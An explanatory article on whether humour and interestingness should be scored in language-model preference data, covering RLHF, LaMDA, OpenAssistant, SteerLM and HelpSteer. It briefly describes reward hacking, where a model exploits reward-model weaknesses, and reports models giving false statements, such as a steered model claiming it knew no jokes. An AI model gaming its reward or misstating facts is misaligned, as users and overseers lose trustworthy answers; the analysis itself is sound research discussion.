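# Should entertainment value be a rated dimension in language model preference data?

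## What preference data are, and what an entertainment score would measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, which makes it fluent but does little to make it answer questions well. To improve its answers, they collect preference data, which are records of people or other models comparing or scoring several answers to the same prompt. They then train the model further to write answers more like the ones rated higher. A rater is anyone who does the comparing or scoring, whether a paid contractor, a volunteer or an ordinary user.

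Some preference datasets record only which answer is better overall. Others add separate scores for named qualities, or rated dimensions, such as correctness or clarity. Entertainment value, meaning how interesting, witty or pleasantly surprising a reader finds an answer, could be one of them. Whether it should be depends a good deal on how training turns ratings into model behaviour.

### From ratings to behaviour

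The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, and those steps are still the usual way to explain RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how well raters would like the answer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

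That last step also penalized the model for drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that this penalty is used because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a language model trained hard against it may exploit its weaknesses. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that lacks the quality the score was meant to measure.

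One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Models also often replace people as raters. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that nobody outside the laboratories knows the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest systems. In all of these versions, the comparisons determine which answers the language model becomes more likely to give.

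To get from pairs to numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training starts from the raters' actual choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

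Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, not absolute levels. For a quality like humour, this means the comparisons can't show when an answer is funny enough. If raters keep preferring the funnier answer in each pair, the reward keeps rising with funniness across the range the data cover, and possibly beyond it.

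The single number also doesn't show why the rater preferred an answer. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many different models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was also more up to date and more cautious. One label can't show which of these differences influenced the rater, so the reward model has to estimate that from thousands of other pairs. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert lists what ends up in that one number: honesty and helpfulness, but also tone, length, taste, the rater's culture and the layout of the screen.

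### Interesting, witty, novel, engaging

"Entertaining" covers several things that come apart easily. Take the question "How long does Venus take to turn once on its axis?" and four answers, all correct:

- **A.** About 243 Earth days, which is longer than its year of about 225.
- **B.** About 243 Earth days, which makes for a very long Monday.
- **C.** About 243 Earth days, as the teapot counts its velvet.
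- **D.** About 243 Earth days. But that isn't the strangest thing about Venus. Want to hear it?

Answer A is interesting because it catches attention with a fact that most people don't expect. Answer B is witty but adds no information. Answer C is novel, since hardly anyone has written that sentence before, but it isn't useful. Answer D may well do best on engagement signals, because it holds something back to get a reply. Engagement signals are traces of user behaviour, such as a reaction, a longer chat or a return visit, that a company can use in place of a rating.

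Novelty is the easiest of these to compute and probably the worst substitute for the others. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge thousands of expressions from human and AI fiction. An expression counted as creative if a writer found that it was original and that it made sense both alone and in its passage. Expressions with unusual wording were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of the judgements on the quarter with the rarest wording were "not creative". About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer called creative had less unusual wording than average.

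*Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People* (Fayn, MacCann and colleagues, 2015) summarises earlier work on how people respond to art, poetry and film, which offers an explanation that fits the teapot. Novelty produces interest when a person can make sense of it and confusion when they can't. Pleasure goes with ease of understanding and, in some of that work, falls as novelty rises. So scores for surprise, interest and enjoyment could rank the same answers differently. The rankings would also shift with what the reader already knows, since an astronomer, for example, won't find A interesting.

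Researchers don't use the words consistently either. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes a Google chatbot, made interestingness one of three quality scores and aimed to raise it "distinctly from" the model's ability to keep the user talking. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) credits its interestingness measure to that work, but it asked raters whether a response was likely to be engaging or to appeal to the conversation partner. Answer D does well on that wording. There is some evidence that being interesting differs from keeping users talking. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Hardy, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) had users chat with several models and found that the one they rated most interesting was not clearly the one they most wanted to keep talking to, since another model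 with more specific replies did about as well.

### Three ways in

Entertainment can enter preference data as a separate score, if the rating form asks for one. It can also enter through user behaviour. Lambert describes products that ask users to choose between two answers, or that put a thumbs-up button under each reply, and a few companies, including Chai, Meta and OpenAI, have rewarded models based on what users react to. Finally, entertainment can influence a rater's overall judgement even if the form and the rater never mention it.

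*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this last route. A user types "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One answer plays along with the joke while granting that the sum is 2. The other says no, the answer is 2, and explains the difference between adding digits and placing them side by side. Seven people compared the two. All seven found the playful answer funnier, and six found the other more rigorous, with one undecided. Asked which was better overall, four chose the playful answer, one chose the correction and two didn't choose. They largely agreed on what each answer was like, but differed over how much a joke should count when it's unclear whether the user is joking. The pair came from a public dataset whose own label favours the correction, so a reward model trained on that label would learn the opposite preference from one trained on the seven people's overall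 choices.

For this reason, preference data can reflect raters' taste for humour even if the form doesn't ask about it. Suppose raters see only the question "Which answer is better?" and many pairs in which both answers are equally correct and clear, but one contains a joke. If raters choose the answer with the joke 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the reward gap at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so the reward model learns to score an answer about 0.4 higher when it contains a joke. If they choose it 40% of the time, the model learns to score it about 0.4 lower. Humour has no effect only if the paired answers never differ in it or the raters' choices don't depend on it.

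Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such hidden weights in seven widely used datasets. Their method finds recurring differences between paired answers, then tests which ones predict the preferred answer when length is held equal. Answers with jokes or an informal tone won more often in some datasets and less often in others. These are correlations, and they can be accidental. In one dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A model can learn this penalty and apply it to questions where sustainability is relevant. It could learn to penalise jokes in the same way if they happened to cluster in careless answers.

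The hidden weight may also vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM received ratings from one end of the scale to the other, and suggests that the quality that most influences a verdict may depend on what stands out to the rater at that moment.

### Scoring a quality without rewarding it

Adding an entertainment rating to the form does not commit developers to making the model funnier. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers, but they also gave each one an overall quality mark from 1 to 7 and ticked a box if it made things up. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings and used the marks to evaluate the results. Lambert describes it as common practice to train on rankings and collect ratings as metadata.

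We can write the total reward as quality plus w times entertainment, where w is a weight that someone has to choose. A positive w rewards entertainment. If a developer leaves out the entertainment score, the raters set w through their overall verdicts, according to how they happen to feel about entertainment, even if the developer intended it to be zero. If those verdicts already favour jokes, adding a separate humour score rewards the same joke twice.

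Holding the quality constant takes more work. *ODIN* (2024) describes a way to do this for length, since reward models tend to favour long answers whether or not they are better. The reward model gets two outputs, one trained to track length and the other trained to be unrelated to it, and the developers discard the length output before training the language model. The same method could in principle work for wit, but a computer can count words, while a score for wit has to come from a rater or from a model imitating one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) discusses a version that keeps the length output but varies its weight with the prompt, so that length counts where the request calls for it. That seems closer to what people want for humour, since a request for a birthday toast and a question about drug doses should not have the same value of w.

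Developers can also use entertainment scores without adding them to the reward. They can filter the data for pairs in which a funny wrong answer beat a dull right one and have someone check them. They can balance the data so that jokes appear as often in losing answers as in winning ones, which keeps the reward model from learning to favor or penalize jokes. They can also use the scores to train a setting that lets each user choose a dry or playful style. If the score does feed the reward, developers can count it only for answers that have already passed an accuracy check.

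### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how often the answers are right. Calibration is the match between how confident an answer sounds, or the probability the model states, and how often it is right. The two can move separately. Say three assistants each answer ten quiz questions:

| Assistant | Stated confidence on each answer | Right out of ten | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 7 | Well calibrated |
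| Q | 95% | 7 | Badly calibrated, as accurate as P |
| R | 50% | 5 | Well calibrated, less accurate than P |

A user of Q gets as many right answers as a user of P, but no warning about the three wrong ones. With only ten questions, some of this could be luck, and a real test would use hundreds. In ordinary prose, writers show how confident they are with words like "certainly" and "I think", and they change these same words when they try to be livelier.

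Raters' judgments vary with how confident an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors paid raters marked with those found in their own careful checks. The raters missed factual errors in both cases, but missed more when the tone was assertive. Perceived assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, though the study could not determine which drove the other. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting reduced an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, which they connect with earlier findings that training on this dataset makes models overconfident. Neither group tested whether humour affects accuracy or confidence. Rewarding wit could plausibly encourage overconfidence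 too, since a caveat usually weakens a punchline, but a model could also learn to joke about what it doesn't know.

### The case for a separate score, and the case against

The argument in favour is mostly that raters respond to entertainment anyway, and a separate score lets developers see how much it counts and change that. People also seem to agree more about specific qualities than about which answer is better overall. In a study by Cao and colleagues, seven people judging 21 selected cases agreed 92.8% of the time about named qualities and 57.6% about which answer was better. The researchers chose those cases because AI judges had split on them, which inflates the gap, but the AI judges showed a smaller gap in the same direction across the full set of 50,013 pairs, 88.2% against 74.0%. Developers can also reweight separate scores. When the team kept the AI judges' scores on 87 qualities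 and fitted only new weights, the judges' average agreement with reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer who decided that jokes counted for too much could reduce their weight without going back to the raters. Thoppilan and colleagues also worry that a model scored only on making sense will learn to be safe and boring.

The case against an entertainment score starts with doubt that it would measure entertainment. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual, yet raters marked them down on factuality. If disliking an answer lowers its factuality score, liking one probably raises it, so a funny answer may be rated more accurate than it is. They also found that raters can be primed, so asking about wit might make raters give it more weight in their overall judgment. *Assessing the Capabilities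 of LLMs in Humor* (2025), which scored replies in the Japanese comedy game oogiri on dimensions including novelty and funniness, found that AI raters gave high marks even to off-topic replies. Someone may also train a language model on the score, and the model could learn to raise it with exclamation marks and emoji more easily than with jokes. Correcting for those might not be enough, since *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing one bias can lead a model to exploit another.

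## LaMDA: interestingness as one of three quality scores

LaMDA, Google's 2022 family of chatbot models, was scored separately for interestingness. The largest model had 137 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Google's earlier chatbot, Meena, had been rated on two narrower questions.

### Meena's two questions

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked raters whether each reply from the chatbot Meena made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to what the other person had just said. If someone says "I love tennis", a reply about Roger Federer is specific, while "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks. Meena's overall score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

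The team included the specificity question because a bot can make sense while saying almost nothing. To show this, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. But they rated none of GenericBot's replies as specific, so its average across sensibleness and specificity was 35%, compared with DialoGPT's 51%.

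Adiwardana and colleagues tried further questions in pilot studies but left them out, either because the questions added no information or because raters agree less about more subjective qualities. Agreement was already lower for specificity (66%) than for sense (76%). Other researchers had asked raters about interestingness, including in a 2019 experiment, but the team preferred specificity, a related quality that raters could agree on. They suggested that later work might measure humour.

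Meena could already joke a little, though nobody had rewarded it for joking. In one chat it wrote that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences", and that horses go to "Hayvard". In another it told the old joke about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. It then reused the punchline for a chicken and, after the user asked it to stop, for a mouse.

### Why LaMDA got a third score

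As models improved, Thoppilan and colleagues found that sense and specificity no longer captured everything that made a reply good. Their example is the question "How do I throw a ball?" A model could answer that you pick the ball up and then throw it, which makes sense and is specific to the question but doesn't help. A more satisfying answer describes holding the ball firmly in both hands, swinging your arm down and up again, and extending your elbow as you let go. Thoppilan and colleagues called the missing quality interestingness and expected interesting replies to make conversation better.

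The raters' instructions were broader than this example. Raters were to choose "Interesting" if a reply would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or for "anything insightful, unexpected, or witty". They were to choose "Not interesting" if the reply was monotonous and predictable, or if they weren't sure.

So a clear explanation, a surprising fact and a pun could all earn the same interestingness score. The better answer about the ball is more informative, but not funny or surprising. A model could raise its score by explaining things better without becoming wittier, and no one could tell from the score alone whether its explanations or its wit had improved. OpenAssistant, a later volunteer project, rated humour on a separate scale.

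### Who could earn the label

To collect the labels, Google had people hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any topic, of 14 to 30 turns each. Thoppilan and colleagues give the total as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, without explaining the difference. The larger figure fits the required length, at about 19 turns per conversation, but the smaller gives fewer than 10. Perhaps the smaller figure counts only LaMDA's turns.

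Five other people then rated each reply, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each question they saw. Google used a gate, a rule that counts one score only if an answer has first passed another. Raters who didn't say "yes" to sense never saw the other two questions, and the team recorded both as "no". Raters who said "yes" to sense but not to specificity never saw the question about interest. A reply earned a label if at least three of the five raters said "yes".

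A reply therefore counted as interesting only if three raters had each answered "yes" to all three questions. This excluded amusing nonsense, such as the teapot answer about Venus, and any quip that would work equally well in other conversations, however funny.

The gate also offered some protection against false answers, since raters were told to mark anything factually wrong as not making sense, and to do the same if in doubt. But they were asked to use common sense, while a separate group checked facts with a search tool. People relying on common sense notice absurd errors more easily than plausible ones. Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors when the tone is assertive, which suggests that a false reply could pass the gate if it was confident and lively.

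### How the score was used

Google trained LaMDA to predict these labels as well as to write replies. When a user wrote something, the model produced several candidate replies and estimated how likely each was to count as sensible, specific, interesting and safe. It discarded candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then ranked the rest by this formula:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

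The user saw the candidate response with the highest score. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sense three times the weight of each of the other two qualities because they found this worked well for all their measures.

They also used the predictions to choose training material. They had the model score 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, kept the 800,000 that it scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained LaMDA to write replies like those. The interest score thus affected both how the model wrote and which of its drafts reached the user, without any reinforcement learning.

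These labels differ from the comparisons used to train most reward models. P(interesting) estimates the probability that raters would call a reply interesting, not how interesting it is. Once that probability is close to 1, making the reply funnier barely raises it, whereas a reward learned from comparisons can keep rising.

### Why a threefold weight is not a gate

The formula looks as if it puts sense first, but it lets a lively reply make up for being doubtful. Suppose LaMDA has two candidates:

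| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull and correct | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.65 |
| Lively and doubtful | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3.95 |

The lively reply has a 25% chance of not making sense, five times that of the dull reply, but it still scores higher. Relative to the dull reply, it loses 0.60 points for its lower P(sensible), which has a weight of three, but gains 0.20 for specificity and 0.70 for interest. The dull reply would score higher only if the weight on sense were above 4.5. Even then, a lively reply could beat a dull one if it were only slightly less likely to make sense.

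These numbers are invented, and a model that had learned the raters' gate perfectly wouldn't produce them. Every reply labelled interesting was also labelled sensible, so P(interesting) should never be higher than P(sensible). But the formula has the same problem with numbers the gate allows. If we lower the lively reply's other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.70, it still scores higher, 3.70 to 3.65.

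If LaMDA had considered only candidates with a P(sensible) of at least 0.9, it would have rejected the lively reply, however interesting. Google used this kind of gate for safety scores. For sense, it used a gate when collecting labels but only a weight when choosing replies.

### What happened to interest and accuracy

Thoppilan and colleagues tested the models on 1,477 short conversations, with five raters judging each reply. They measured groundedness separately, on 784 turns of dialogue. Groundedness is the share of replies making claims about the outside world whose claims a known source supports. The results for the largest model, in percentages, were:

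| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 57.9 |
| Trained on quality and safety labels | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 67.9 |
| Full LaMDA, with a fact-checking stage | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 73.2 |

Raters judged the full model's replies interesting more often than replies that paid crowdworkers wrote for the same test. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that this may be a weak baseline, because interesting replies are hard to write and the workers had little training and no financial incentive to write especially well.

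Most of the largest model's rise from 15.8% to 25.7% could have come from giving fewer vague replies. Many more of its replies were specific after fine-tuning, and only specific replies could count as interesting in the training data. If the test used the same rule, about 32% of the model's specific replies were interesting before fine-tuning and about 33% afterwards. That share rose more in the smaller models, from 23% to 31% in the smallest and from 24% to 29% in the middle one, so the training may have helped them more directly.

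Groundedness rose by 10 points when the team trained the largest model on the quality and safety labels, before adding the fact-checking stage. This is weak evidence against the worry that scoring interest makes a model less accurate. But the same training also rewarded sense, specificity and safety, and the team didn't report results for a version trained without the interest labels, so those labels' separate effect on accuracy is unknown. The team didn't measure calibration. Groundedness is also an imperfect measure of truth, because a source can be wrong.

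### A false "did you know"

The fact-checking stage worked on a draft before the user saw it. Google had trained the model to send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to rewrite the draft using the results.

A member of the team asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft reply included praise for how her work had changed over her life and the question, "did you know she was one of the artists that inspired Miró?" That kind of detail might catch someone's attention, but this one is almost certainly false, since Joan Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

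The model then searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" twice. The results didn't support the claim, but according to one of them, Gascoigne had practised ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. The final reply replaced the Miró claim with a question about whether the user knew of her flower arranging, and linked to the source.

A gate would have rejected the draft, perhaps in favour of something duller. The rewrite also changed the opening praise, but it kept the friendly tone and the "did you know", and replaced the false claim with a sourced one. This suggests that a model can be both interesting and accurate if something checks its claims before they go out, although one example chosen by the developers can't show how often this works.

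LaMDA scored 73.2% on groundedness, meaning that more than a quarter of its replies making factual claims lacked support from a known source. In one published conversation, a user kept insisting that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon. LaMDA corrected the user twice, then said Gagarin had brought back moon rocks. When LaMDA answered questions as Mount Everest, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source.

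### Interesting, but not to keep people talking

Thoppilan and colleagues distinguished interestingness from keeping users talking when they compared LaMDA with BlenderBot, another team's chatbot. They said the two teams used crowdworker data in comparable ways, but that their own team was not trying to maximize further interaction with users.

The procedure mostly fits the aim. Raters judged one reply at a time in conversations other people had held, so they weren't deciding whether to keep talking. The team fixed the range of conversation lengths in advance, and the interest label didn't depend on how long a chat lasted or whether anyone came back. Rewarding a model for longer chats creates an incentive to hold things back, and LaMDA's labels created much less of that incentive.

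Still, the two goals overlap in the wording of the instructions. A reply that ends with "Want to hear the strangest thing about Venus?" arouses curiosity, so a rater following the instructions could reasonably call it interesting. The instructions did not tell raters to mark down a reply for withholding information.

The chat experiment in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, where the two qualities diverged, had users rate the replies themselves, using LaMDA's three questions. They marked 36% of replies from an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions as interesting, against 27% for an untuned counterpart. Yet for both models, 91% of replies did not put them off talking to the chatbot again. The interestingness percentages may mix praise with complaints, because users were told to mark replies that were "particularly interesting or boring", so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

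### After LaMDA

Other researchers adopted the three scores, usually to evaluate models. In *Reflect, Not Reflex*, Zhou, Cho and colleagues (2022) had some people note what a speaker might be feeling or what might happen next, and had others write replies from those notes. Raters found the new replies 20% more specific and 13% more interesting than those in the original dialogues, but 4% less sensible. The replies may have made less sense because people were writing from someone else's notes. A reply had to pass on all three scores to count as high quality, so being interesting couldn't compensate for not making sense. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* kept interestingness only as a secondary measure, rated on a five-point scale.

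Google has said much less about whether it still asks raters this question for Gemini, its current family of models. For the first Gemini models, it collected feedback on creativity as well as safety and factuality, but creativity may not mean the same thing as interestingness. *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes a reward model trained on people's relative ratings of responses, without naming the qualities they rated. It mentions interest separately, when explaining how a model picks its next word. Always choosing the most likely word makes responses less creative, so models often have room to pick slightly less likely ones and produce "more interesting responses". The same passage acknowledges that models can produce plausible factual errors, which Google calls "not ideal when factuality matters" but potentially useful for creative or unexpected output.

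Google's raters seem to judge more than content. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the company said that raters across its products also give feedback on "style, format, and other factors". It said these ratings don't directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. So even if the "other factors" include wit, Google might use those ratings only for evaluation.

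Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's training material without specifying what the raters scored. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, Google also mentioned human preference data when asked how it acquires its training data. It scored zero on that question because it did not state its methods.

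## OpenAssistant and HelpSteer: humour scored, set to zero, then dropped

LaMDA's interestingness label covered insight, surprise and wit together. In 2023 OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open chatbot and published its training data, gave humour its own scale. Researchers at NVIDIA used those humour scores to train models, which they set to write without humour by default. They later left humour out of their own datasets, and published their reasons and the correlations behind them.

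### What the volunteers scored

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, produced by more than 13,500 volunteers. Some volunteers wrote questions and others wrote the answers that a good assistant would give. Volunteers also rated messages on five-point scales, including one from "Serious" to "Humorous" and one from "Ordinary" to "Creative", and ranked answers to the same question.

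The *Guidelines* that the non-profit LAION published for the project told raters to look for "sarcasm, a play on words or other humorous embellishments". An answer counted as creative if it took "a unique approach to a problem". Raters were to judge a question's creativity differently, for example by how unlikely anyone was to ask it.

The guidelines told raters to put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" when judging quality and ranking answers, so neither scale was supposed to decide which answer was best. They also told raters to penalise answers that lacked adequate warnings or caveats, and to rank an answer that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Training on such rankings gives a model some incentive to admit ignorance instead of guessing, which should help its calibration.

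Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on the rankings. They stored the humour and creativity scores "for later analysis and application" and released them with the rest of the data, so humour was rated but didn't yet affect any model.

The raters were not a cross-section of the public. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26, and a small number of very active users contributed much of the data. This would matter more if the raters had judged whether jokes were funny, but people with different tastes can still agree that an answer contains a pun.

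### SteerLM: humour as a setting

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, found a use for the scores. They objected that RLHF combines qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity into one reward, which users can't adjust once training is over. Their alternative trains a model to write answers with whatever scores someone requests. It has four steps:

1. **Predict the scores.** The team trained a model on OpenAssistant's labels to read a prompt and an answer and predict seven scores from 0 to 9, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity.
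2. **Score more data.** This model then scored conversations that had no such labels, including about 349,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It also rescored OpenAssistant's own answers, to even out differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. **Train the language model to match the scores.** The language model saw each prompt with a line such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9" and learned to write the answer that had received those scores.
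4. **Train it on its own answers.** The team asked the model for answers of the highest quality, with various levels of the other attributes. The predictor scored what the model wrote, and the team trained the model again on those answers with the scores they had actually received.

Step 3 raises P(answer | prompt, scores), the probability of an answer given the prompt and the answer's scores. RLHF instead raises the expected reward, which can keep rising with humour. SteerLM's training doesn't favour any level of humour, and whoever uses the model chooses the level. Even poor answers are useful in training, because they show the model what a low quality score means. When NVIDIA explained the method to developers, it named helpfulness, humour and creativity as example attributes.

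The team demonstrated the humour setting on only two prompts and used no raters. Asked "What's a good way to spend a day?", the model listed activities when humour was between 0 and 3. At 6, it added a reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed at a reasonable hour. At 9, it answered "By spending it with you, of course!", which may be charming but doesn't help the user plan a day.

The other prompt was "Tell me a joke". With humour at 9 the model told one, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any jokes. Dong and colleagues suggest that this could suit a chatbot that has to stay formal. But the reply is untrue, since the same model can tell a joke at a higher setting, and it's a poor answer to someone who asked for one. A humour setting of 0 therefore steers the model to write like the most serious answers in its training data, whatever the user wants.

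For their main tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0, including humour and creativity. University-educated volunteers ranked the model's answers against those of other chatbots, and from these rankings the team estimated that it would beat ChatGPT 3.5 about 59% of the time. They didn't repeat the comparison with humour turned up, so the result doesn't show that 0 is the best choice. They also didn't measure whether the humour setting changed accuracy or calibration.

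### NVIDIA's reasons for dropping the scale

One month later the group published its own dataset in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 American contractors scored 37,120 model-written answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not on humour or creativity.

HelpSteer was partly an attempt to fix problems with models trained on OpenAssistant. These models sometimes made factual errors, lost coherence, oversimplified or ran on too long. They also did poorly at tasks such as summarising, classifying or extracting information from a supplied text. OpenAssistant had few examples of these tasks, perhaps because volunteers found the long prompts unappealing, so HelpSteer included many more.

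Wang and colleagues argued that humour and creativity can make answers more useful in tasks such as story writing, but contribute nothing in others, such as text classification, and could do harm in formal business settings. They supported this with correlations between each quality and raters' overall scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, −1 means that one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship.

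| Quality | Dataset | Correlation with overall score | Mean score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.85 | 2.84 |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.63 | 3.30 |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | 0.26 | 1.53 |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.24 | 1.44 |
| Creativity | OpenAssistant | 0.34 | 1.58 |
| Humour | OpenAssistant | −0.10 | 0.72 |

The overall score is helpfulness in HelpSteer and quality in OpenAssistant. Wang and colleagues concluded that creativity and humour can improve an answer but aren't essential to helpfulness and sometimes detract from it.

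The HelpSteer team initially kept OpenAssistant's scores for quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, and used SteerLM to train a model on them along with HelpSteer's own five scores. By default, they requested a score of 4 for every attribute except humour, creativity and toxicity, which they set to 0, steering the model away from jokes as well as insults.

OpenAssistant's four old labels seemed to help. When the team trained a version without them, the score on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, fell from 7.54 to 7.36. Accuracy hardly changed. The score on TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers over false ones, went from 0.561 to 0.556. But the team never removed humour by itself, so the quality label alone could explain the whole difference. They also didn't measure calibration.

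### How much the correlations show

The figure of −0.10 is decent evidence that the amount of humour in an OpenAssistant answer was a poor guide to its quality. It is much weaker evidence about whether a good joke improves an answer.

OpenAssistant's scale measured whether humour was present, so a joke that fell flat still counted. The earlier answer gave the length of a day on Venus as 243 Earth days, "which makes for a very long Monday". Another answer might give the same figure and add that Venus really needs to get its spin together. A rater could mark both as highly humorous while finding only one funny. If good jokes raise quality and bad jokes lower it by the same amount, the correlation between humour and quality could be close to zero even though every joke affected quality. Detecting this would also require a question about whether the joke worked.

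The correlation also combines requests that invite jokes with requests that don't. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 20 of them birthday toasts and 80 of them replies to factual questions:

| Request | Humorous answers | Serious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday toast | 10, each with quality 4 | 10, each with quality 2 |
| Factual question | 20, each with quality 2 | 60, each with quality 3 |

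Humour adds two points to a toast and takes one point off a factual answer. Over all 100 answers, the correlation between humour and quality is about −0.15. From that number alone, someone might decide that humour hardly matters, but a developer who removed humour would make every funny toast worse. Separate correlations for each type of request would show the difference, but the published figures don't include them.

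The instructions probably lowered the correlation too. OpenAssistant's raters were supposed to judge quality by accuracy and helpfulness first. If they did, a joke would probably not have raised the quality score, however much they enjoyed it.

The mean humour score was also only 0.72 out of 4, so most answers must have been fairly serious, and we can learn little from the data about very funny ones. Wang and colleagues treat the low means for humour and creativity as a further sign that these qualities don't explain helpfulness. But complexity and verbosity, which they kept, had lower means and correlations than creativity. The comparison is rough because the two datasets used different raters and prompts, but the numbers can't have been the only reason for deciding which qualities to keep.

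HelpSteer's stated reasons for keeping complexity and verbosity were that people tend to trust experts more and that longer answers tend to do better with raters, perhaps because they contain more relevant information. These reasons are partly about what influences readers, so humour could qualify on the same grounds.

The high figure for correctness also needs careful reading, because HelpSteer's definition required an answer to cover everything in the instruction as well as avoid mistakes. An answer that didn't do what the user asked would lose marks for both correctness and helpfulness, which brings the two scores closer together. The definition also covers humour occasionally. If a user asks for a limerick about tax returns and gets a sober paragraph, raters should mark the answer as incorrect, but they have nowhere to record whether a limerick is any good.

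NVIDIA's argument about different tasks is stronger than its argument from correlations, because most people would agree without any data that a joke can help a story and spoil a contract summary. But that difference is mainly a reason to vary humour's weight with the request, and SteerLM already let businesses turn humour off.

### HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the same five scores but took more than 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. These prompts were more conversational than the documents in HelpSteer, so the worry about jokes in business writing presumably applied to fewer of them. At least three people rated each answer. Helpfulness now had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, and its correlation with verbosity had fallen from 0.26 to 0.06.

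The team welcomed the fall but continued to score verbosity. Predicting length separately can help a reward model distinguish length from quality, as in *ODIN*. The same argument would support a humour score even if humour were uncorrelated with quality.

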